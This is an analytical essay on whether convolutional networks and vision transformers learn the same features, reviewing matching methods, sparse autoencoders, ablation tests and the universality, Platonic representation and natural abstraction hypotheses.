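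In one experiment, the matches held to some extent outside the generated images. The team used StyleGAN-XL to reconstruct 5,000 real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, with and without a requirement that matched units have similar maps. The requirement raised the reconstruction quality from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels, or about 28% less squared error in the pixels. The paper doesn't compare this with randomly paired units, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on correct matches.

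### How many matches would chance produce?

Mutual matching always finds something. With two units in each network, there are four correlations, and the highest of them is a mutual best match even if all four are noise. With $n$ units in one network and $m$ in the other, each score has a 1 in $n+m-1$ chance of being the highest for both of its units, if the scores are independent random numbers. The expected number of mutual best matches is therefore

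$$\frac{nm}{n+m-1}$$

For two networks of 40,000 units, this is about 20,000, or half of each network.

Scores in real networks are not independent, so researchers have to measure the chance level. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, where they matched image generators with three families of ViT (OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio) using 50,000 generated images and $K=1$. When they shuffled one network's responses so that these no longer lined up with the other's, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and larger networks did not have systematically more. That is far below 20,000, probably because a few units are the best match for very many others, and each can have only one mutual partner. Untrained networks also produced few matches.

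In trained networks, the number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. At that rate, going from 40,000 neurons to 600,000 would multiply the matches by between 4 and 7, but matches as a fraction of all neurons would fall to between 26% and 44% of the earlier value. Dravid and colleagues explain this by a shortage of neurons. In their model, the most useful features each have their own neuron, while the rest share neurons in combinations that differ between networks. Larger networks can then have more features in common even as a growing majority of their neurons have no match.

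The study's shuffling test does not rule out false matches caused by position alone. It appears to shuffle positions as well as images, so two units that always mark the left half of the picture would add to the real count of matches but not to the chance level. A stricter test would pair network A's response to one image with network B's response to another while keeping the positions in order, as in the centre baseline for heatmaps. The study included only transformers, so it does not measure how often features match between CNNs and ViTs.

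Selecting matches also inflates their correlations. If two units each respond strongly in only one image, and happen to respond in the same cell, their correlation can be close to 1 but will disappear on new images. Choosing the matches on one set of images and reporting their correlations on another avoids this inflation.

### Splitting a layer into sparse features

A unit that responds to several unrelated patterns is hard to match even if the other network has a unit for each of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the patterns. It is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activity $x$ as a few features from a long dictionary and then rebuilds the activity from them:

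$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = zD$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. Each row of $D$ is one feature's direction in the layer, and training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and a dictionary of three features: beak $(1,0)$, feathers $(0,1)$ and wheel $(0.6,0.8)$. The activity $(3,4)$ could be 3 of beak plus 4 of feathers, or 5 of wheel. If $k=1$, the autoencoder can use only one feature, and only wheel rebuilds the activity exactly. A "bird's head" feature in the same direction, in place of wheel, would rebuild it just as well.

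Separately trained autoencoders may learn different features because several dictionaries can fit the same activity. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) cites a paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose whose title reports this for autoencoders trained on the same data. If an autoencoder trained on a ResNet learns a beak feature and one trained on a ViT does not, the difference may come from the autoencoders. The baseline for this comparison is the agreement between two autoencoders trained on the same network.

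### One dictionary for three transformers

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid matching separate dictionaries by training one set of 6,144 features on three networks together. At each step, they pick one network $i$ at random, encode its activity, and use the resulting features to rebuild the activity of all $M$ networks:

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\big\lVert A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)}\big\rVert_F$$

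Here $A^{(j)}$ is network $j$'s activity, $\Psi^{(i)}$ is network $i$'s encoder, and $D^{(j)}$ holds the directions of the shared features in network $j$. Each feature has the same index in every network but its own direction in each. The three networks are DINOv2, SigLIP, which learns from captions as CLIP does, and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. All three are transformers, so the results can't show whether a CNN would share the features.

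Two scores measure sharing. Firing entropy shows whether a feature is active equally often in each network. With $p_i$ for network $i$'s share of all the times that the feature is active, it is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A feature that is active 100 times in each of the three networks scores 1. If it is active 100 times in two of them and never in the third, it scores 0.63, and if it is active in only one network, it scores 0. The measured scores had one peak at 1, with over 1,000 features, and another near 0.6. Few features scored below 0.2.

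A feature can activate equally often in each network but on different patches, so the second score is the share of a feature's activations in one network that occur on the same patch in all three. This share was 50 to 80% for the hundred or so most important features, but much lower on average. The table shows these averages and how many of the shared features closely resemble features found by an autoencoder trained on a single network.

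| Network | Activations on the same patch in all three | Shared features also found separately | Features specific to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 27% | 26% | converging perspective lines, tilted views, depth, corners of boxes |
| SigLIP | 34% | 23% | a thing together with text about it |
| ViT trained on labels | 33% | 38% | none described |

The features common to all three networks ranged from yellow, blue and curves to bolts, dog faces and the open jaws of animals. Thasarathan and colleagues found the features using ImageNet's training images and measured how much the networks shared them on the separate validation images, so these features aren't just accidents of the images used to find them.

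But the training itself favours shared features, as Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that only DINOv2 uses can lower one of the three terms in the loss, while a feature common to all the networks can lower all three. The scarcity of single-network features is therefore partly a result of the method.

### Are shared features the important ones?

Thasarathan and colleagues also conclude that the most important features are highly shared. They define a feature's importance as the squared length of its average contribution to the rebuilt activity. The correlation between importance and the number of joint activations was 0.63 across all features and 0.89 among those with more than 1,000 joint activations.

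Part of this correlation comes from how common a feature is. Suppose a background feature is active on 10,000 patches in each network, 3,000 of them jointly, while a beak feature is active on 100 patches in each, 90 of them jointly. If both are equally strong when active, the background feature's average contribution is 100 times larger, which makes its importance 10,000 times higher. It also has far more joint activations, even though they cover only 30% of its patches, compared with 90% for the beak feature. Frequency may not explain the whole correlation, because the most important features also have a higher share of joint activations.

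*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, found almost no relation. It used 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and the last internal layers of 162 networks, including 99 CNNs and 51 transformers. For each network, the team made a table of similarities between photographs, much as CKA does, and split it into 50 non-negative dimensions. One dimension might have high values for animals, another for red things. For every two networks, they then matched the dimensions one to one, measured how well the matched dimensions agreed, and corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs.

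A dimension's average agreement with its partners in other networks ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, whereas repeating the analysis on the same network typically gave 0.84. A dimension's importance, measured as how much worse the fit to the table was without it, was unrelated to how widely other networks shared it (rank correlation 0.01). The two studies measure importance differently, and neither measures the effect on a label.

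People found widely shared dimensions much easier to name. They saw no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. The most shared dimensions mostly grouped photographs by kind of object. As with CKA, two networks can share such a dimension even if one identifies birds by their beaks and the other by their feathers.

Among 64 networks trained on the same ImageNet labels, the average amount of sharing did not differ significantly between CNNs, transformers and two smaller groups, but architecture could account for anywhere from none to 29% of the variation. These averages don't directly compare sharing within a family with sharing across families. A complete split between CNNs and transformers is still unlikely. If they had no dimensions in common, the CNNs' scores should have been about twice the transformers', because each CNN had 98 others to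 agree with and each transformer had only 50. Mahner and colleagues could test for a partial split by averaging the CNN–CNN and CNN–transformer pairs separately.

### Edges, curves and patch borders

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) catalogues about 6,600 sparse features, with descriptions written by people, from every layer of three ViTs (one trained on labels, CLIP's ViT and DINOv2). Features in early layers mostly respond to colours, lines and other simple patterns, and those in later layers to object parts and whole objects. One feature in the label-trained ViT responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

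Many of these features resemble ones found earlier in CNNs, including edges, curves and coarse textures. Each curve feature in the ViT's second layer responds most to curves at one angle, and together they cover all angles, much like the curve detectors in CNNs. The catalogue includes no CNN, so the comparison relies on published descriptions rather than matched responses to the same images.

A CNN and a ViT may produce different maps even for a pattern they both detect. A feature for L-shaped corners in the ViT's first layer responds when the corner lies within one patch, but not when a patch border splits it. The first layers of VGG and ResNet have no such fixed borders, so if the corner moves by a few pixels, a CNN's corner unit may keep responding while the ViT's stops.

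Other ViT features respond to a particular row, column or patch. These position features are sharp in early layers and more spread out in later ones. They could match CNN units based on position alone.

### Removing a feature and watching the label

Matched features are evidence about how networks choose labels only if those features affect the class scores. The image edits in *Rosetta Neurons* don't show whether a classifier uses its matched units, because they change the matching units in the image generator instead. One edit, for example, turns down a generator unit to empty a glass of beer in a picture.

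Ablation tests whether a feature matters by removing it from the network and leaving the image unchanged. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), suppressing a "blue feathers" feature changes a ViT's prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. *Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025), a later version of the paper, edits features at individual patches, so this method could test whether a feature matters in one place but not another.

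Experiments that remove features need a control, as the ViT catalogue shows. For each of 1,500 ImageNet validation images, it traced the features that contributed most to the class score back through the layers. It then removed either those features or all the others, by setting them to their usual activity. The table gives the results for the ViT trained on labels, averaged over different numbers of selected features.

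| Test | Traced features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the class score that remains when only these are kept | 94.1% | 30.2% |
| Share of the class score lost when only these are removed | 99.6% | 78.1% |

Removing random features lowered the score nearly as much as removing the traced ones, so a large drop is weak evidence on its own. Keeping only the selected features distinguished traced from random features much better.

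None of these studies applies either test to features matched between a CNN and a ViT. Suppose a ResNet and a ViT have matching beak features, and removing the feature from each network lowers the ResNet's goldfinch score by 30% and the ViT's by 1%. If removing other features of similar strength lowers each score by about 1%, both networks have the beak feature but only the ResNet relies on it. Such a test would have to remove every unit that responds to beaks, because a network with five such units may score almost the same after losing one.

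Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, instead build networks in which each feature's contribution to the score is exact. Both their CNNs and their ViTs use B-cos layers, which replace the usual weighted sum $w \cdot x$. With $\hat{w}$ for the weights scaled to length 1, the output is

$$(\hat{w}\cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(x,\hat{w})\rvert^{B-1}$$

For any one image, the network then acts as a single set of weights applied to its input. A sparse autoencoder inside the network supplies the features, and later layers receive only its reconstruction of the activity. Each class score is therefore a sum of feature contributions, and each feature's activity is a sum of pixel contributions. In one picture of a school bus, a "yellow" feature contributes 4.3% of the class score. Multiplying the pixel weights that produce a score by the image therefore gives the exact score.

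An input's exact contribution to the output can still differ from the effect of removing that input. For example, with $\hat{w}=(1,0)$, $B=2$ and the input $(3,4)$, the cosine is 0.6 and the output is $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$, all of it from the first number. The second number contributes zero, but removing it raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The contributions describe how the network reached its score for this image, but finding out what would change that score still requires ablation.

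Parchami-Araghi and colleagues train a separate dictionary for each network, so a "wheel" feature in a CNN is not automatically matched to one in a ViT. Rosetta matching could pair the features by comparing their maps, and the exact contributions would then show how much of each network's score comes from each pair. The result would hold for B-cos networks, but ordinary ResNets and ViTs might rely on different features.

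## What agreement would say about structure independent of architecture

Suppose a ResNet and a ViT relied on matching beak features at the same place in the same photographs. Researchers who look for such matches usually want to draw a wider conclusion, and three hypotheses differ in how wide that conclusion is. The universality hypothesis concerns features and circuits inside neural networks. The Platonic representation hypothesis also covers networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, and adds a claim about what they converge on. The natural abstraction hypothesis extends to minds in general, including human ones. Universality has the narrowest scope of the three but requires the most detailed match, because the connections between features must be similar as well as the features themselves.

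### Universality

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in four CNNs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet). The same four networks also had units that respond where fine detail meets a smooth area, which often happens at the edge of an object.

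Feature agreement between a CNN and a ViT would extend this evidence to a very different design. But Olah and colleagues point out that two features can be highly correlated and still differ, as with detectors for fur texture and for a dog's body. Spatial agreement could help tell such features apart if the maps are fine enough, especially on images of something like a fur rug, where only the texture detector should respond.

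Researchers studying the curve detectors in InceptionV1 did more than measure correlation. They tested the detectors on artificial curves, rotated images until the detector for the next angle took over, and rebuilt the detectors by setting weights by hand. If a unit in a ResNet and a unit in a ViT both passed these tests, that would be much better evidence of a shared feature than a high correlation between the two.

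Finding matching features would not test the claim about circuits. In InceptionV1, a 5×5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one, with the positive weights arranged along the curve. An attention layer computes its mixing weights separately for each image, so it has no fixed grid to compare with this one. Before testing the claim, researchers would have to decide what counts as the same circuit in a ViT.

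### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks with different training data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, and the paper compares images and text to those shadows.

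The hypothesis is about how similarly a network represents any two inputs, not about single features. The network's kernel, $K(x,x') = \langle f(x), f(x')\rangle$, measures this similarity, where $f(x)$ is the network's internal response to input $x$. Huh and colleagues compare two networks' kernels by finding each input's $k$ nearest neighbours in both networks and measuring the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Among 78 vision models with various architectures and training objectives, those that did well on more tasks had more similar kernels than the weaker ones.

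They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also work out a possible endpoint for an idealised world made of separate events. A network that learns which events occur close together ends up with a kernel equal, apart from a constant, to the events' pointwise mutual information:

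$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If beaks and head feathers each appear in 12% of scenes and appear together in 10%, their pointwise mutual information is $\log(0.10/0.0144)$, or about 1.9. Independent events score 0. Beaks and head feathers would therefore be very similar in a converged representation, which makes it harder to tell which of them a classifier relies on.

Complete convergence would also require a kind of spatial agreement. Let $x'$ be a copy of photograph $x$ with one patch hidden. The distance between a network's responses to the two pictures depends only on its kernel:

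$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2 = K(x,x) + K(x',x') - 2K(x,x')$$

If a ResNet and a ViT had identical kernels for all pictures, hiding a patch would change both networks' responses by the same amount, so heatmaps showing the size of the change for each patch would match. Differences between the heatmaps would be evidence against complete convergence, unless pictures with hidden patches fall outside the "reality" that the networks are supposed to model. Matching heatmaps would be weaker evidence for complete convergence, because two networks can respond equally strongly to the loss of a bird's head for different reasons.

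Huh and colleagues don't claim that convergence is complete. Agreement between their vision and language models reached only 0.16, meaning they shared about 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

### Objections from 2026

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes part of the reported convergence to how researchers measure it. CKA is above zero even for unrelated layers when the number of images is limited. If two layers of $d$ neurons contain only independent noise, their CKA over $n$ images is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 images, that is 0.2 for 256 neurons and 0.5 for 1,024 neurons, so wider networks look more alike. Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers inflates the score further, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

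To correct for both effects, they shuffled one model's inputs, repeated the whole analysis, and counted only similarity above what shuffling usually produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They see this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, which also implies convergence on neighbours. CNNs and ViTs also differ in width and depth, so CKA comparisons between them need the same correction.

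*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the surviving agreement is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may include unrelated things because the collection has nothing closer. When the collection grew to 15 million pictures and captions, agreement between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable only when the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the collection. But agreement between models trained on the same kind of data remained stable as the collection grew. The objection is therefore serious for agreement between images and text, but much less serious for agreement between a CNN and a ViT.

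Other critics question what the networks are supposed to be converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but argues that they can't be converging on the world's events, because those events are not a representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on the endpoint and notes that performance is linked to similarity only under the nearest-neighbour measure.

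*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds a philosophical objection, the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs with both beaks and head feathers, correlations alone can't settle whether it represents beaks, head feathers or either one. Testing an image network on pictures that show one without the other can rule out some of these answers.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary of whatever information about one part of the world is relevant far away from it. To someone across the garden, a goldfinch's species and position may matter, but the angle of each feather doesn't. His natural abstraction hypothesis says that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that "a wide range of cognitive architectures converge to approximately the same abstract concepts".

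CNNs and ViTs are a narrow sample of cognitive architectures. Both are neural networks that learn by gradually adjusting their weights, often from labels that people chose. Feature agreement between them would slightly support the claim of convergence, but it wouldn't show that the shared features are human concepts, since two networks can also share pixel patterns too faint for people to see. Spatial agreement would be more relevant if networks trained without labels consistently highlighted things people have words for, such as beaks and wings.

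One commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that the success of science shows that short summaries can be useful, but not that they are unique, since several different sets of summaries might work equally well. Another commenter points to traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Western anthropologists had great difficulty understanding this method, although their brains were much like the navigators'.

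Wentworth replies that different minds can have different abstractions. People on an island near the equator, for example, may have no concept of snow. But he claims that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning that none lies arbitrarily close to another, so two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow mean the same thing by it.

This reply suggests a test for image networks. Features from many networks should form separate groups, such as beaks and whole heads, with few features in between. A continuous range from one to the other would count against Wentworth's claim, but the lack of a beak feature in one network would not, because that network may not have needed one. *Natural Abstractions*, a review that also proves some of the theory's results, criticises the research programme's progress and methods.

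### Other explanations of agreement

Networks can agree for reasons that have little to do with any of these hypotheses.

| Possible cause | What the networks might share | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The same training images | Accidents of the collection, such as goldfinches on thistles | Train on collections with no images in common |
| The same labels | Whatever separates the listed classes | Train without labels or with different classes |
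| Objects in the centre | A preference for the middle of the picture | Use the centre baseline and move the objects |
| Similar training recipes | Patterns that survive the same cropping and recolouring | Change the recipe but keep the architecture |
| Selection for ImageNet accuracy | Whatever high-scoring networks need | Include designs that nobody tuned for ImageNet |

These explanations undermine different conclusions. If two networks rely on thistles to recognize goldfinches because they were trained on the same photographs, their agreement is independent of architecture, but it reflects those photographs more than anything essential to goldfinches. If their maps match only because both are bright in the middle, the networks may share no feature at all.

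The effect of selecting which networks to publish is harder to notice. Suppose five designs learn to use texture and five learn to use shape, but only the networks that use texture score well enough on ImageNet to be published. Every published network would use texture, so architecture would seem not to matter, even though it determined which feature each design learned. Huh and colleagues raise a related concern about their own hypothesis, which is that researchers often aim for humanlike systems and that designs suited to the available hardware have an advantage.

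Training recipes can matter, since changing only the recipe greatly reduced the transfer of adversarial perturbations in experiments by Hwang and colleagues. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that similarities among self-supervised vision models carried over to new datasets better than those among networks trained on labels or captions. Shared labels therefore can't fully explain agreement, and some of the agreement among networks trained on labels may depend on the images used to measure it.

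### What 162 vision models share

The May 2026 study by Mahner and colleagues bears on several of these explanations. Their split of each network's similarity table, $S$, into 50 non-negative dimensions takes the form

$$S \approx W W^{T}$$

Each row of $W$ describes a photograph, and each column is a dimension. Suppose one dimension stands for animals and another for yellow things. A goldfinch might score 0.8 and 0.3, a sparrow 0.9 and 0, and a lemon 0 and 0.9. The goldfinch's similarity is then $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ to the sparrow and $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$ to the lemon.

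The study calls a dimension universal if it recurs across many networks. People judged that 80% of the dimensions in the most widely shared group had a common meaning, sometimes along with a common appearance. In the most shared tenth of all dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between kinds of object. In the least shared tenth, about 71% was between pictures of the same kind of object, which can differ in colour, texture or viewpoint. Most networks had both widely shared dimensions and dimensions that few other networks shared.

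Average universality did not differ significantly between architectures, and it was nearly uncorrelated with a network's size (0.08) or ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). The accuracy result fits poorly with Huh and colleagues' finding that more capable vision models were more alike, but the two studies measured similarity and ability differently, so they don't directly contradict each other.

Mahner and colleagues go further than their results allow when they conclude that the training objective doesn't explain universality either. Among ResNet-50s trained on the same images for different tasks, the type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation in universality. Networks trained to recognise objects and scenes scored highest, and those trained on simple image-processing tasks such as removing noise scored lowest, though all of them scored low compared with the full set. Two other comparisons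 of objectives found no significant difference, but the estimated effects were large, and the comparisons included only ten and nine networks, too few to rule out an important effect.

The results for training data are similarly mixed. Networks trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes had similar average universality to those trained on its larger set of about 21,000. Seven CLIP networks of the same design, trained on different web collections, varied less than seven networks picked at random. But among four networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on diverse objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. Universality may therefore depend little on which broad collection a network is trained on, but be lower when the collection is narrow.

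Networks with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in a visual area of macaque brains ($r = 0.74$) and people's choices of the odd one out among three objects ($r = 0.76$). Mahner and colleagues suggest that universal dimensions reflect the visual world itself. The macaque result is more interesting because monkeys don't learn ImageNet labels. But the photographs came from a database organised by human object categories, which may favour dimensions that group pictures the same way. The correlations persisted after the team controlled for how closely each network's dimensions followed those categories. The ranking of networks by universality also largely held on a second set of photographs with cluttered backgrounds and unusual viewpoints.

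The study supports the claim that different architectures group objects in partly similar ways. It did not compare positions in the image, so it provides no evidence of spatial agreement.

### How much an overlap should change the odds

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation $E$ should shift belief between two explanations. Let $H$ be the claim that two networks share learned structure, so that they rely on the same visual patterns. Let $R$ be the claim that they share only the object's position. Then

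$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid R)}$$

Suppose their heatmaps would overlap with probability 0.9 under $H$ and 0.8 under $R$. Observing overlap multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.8 = 1.125$, which raises a 50% probability of $H$ to about 53%. If the maps failed to overlap, the factor would be $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$ and the probability would fall from 50% to about 33%, so a lack of overlap is more informative here than overlap.

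Repeating the test on more photographs with the same two networks adds less evidence than independent tests would, because whatever lets both networks find one object probably lets them find the others too. Ten successes would multiply the odds by about 3.2 only if they were independent.

Some observations would separate the explanations much better. The probabilities below are invented, like those in the example.

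| Observation | If learned structure is shared | If only the object's position is shared | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heatmaps overlap | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.125 |
| They still overlap when the object is in a corner | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| They mark the same part of the object more often than chance | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Reshaping the beak lowers both scores, and smoothing the feathers lowers neither | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |

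Moving the object to a corner is a good test for a preference for the middle of the picture, but it barely helps here, because two networks that find the object by different features will both follow it there. The beak edit is more informative, even though it would fail half the time under $H$, because networks that share only the object's position would rarely pass it.

### What would follow for interpretability

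If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could study a feature once and look for it in every later network. Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table of visual features". In InceptionV1, they traced separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which later combine into a detector for both. Researchers would then expect a corresponding arrangement in a ViT and could predict which changes to the network would disrupt it. They would still need to check how much the label each network assigns depends on the feature.

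If networks shared only neighbourhoods or broad categories, less would carry over. A researcher might translate "bird" from one network to another with a simple learned map, but finding that a ResNet recognises goldfinches by their beaks would not show what a ViT uses. A hospital that replaced a ResNet with an equally accurate ViT would have to examine the new network from the start. Olah and colleagues say that if universality is mostly false, researchers would need to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. They also consider a middle case where some findings transfer and others don't. For example, curve detectors might carry over, while the features used to tell two finches apart might need fresh study.

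The choice of tools would change too. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that most recent methods for aligning representations and extracting concepts implicitly assume that all the data come from one set of underlying causes and that the networks recover them. If only the weak claim holds, it would be safer to find each network's features separately and test which ones match than to use jointly trained dictionaries, which favour shared features.
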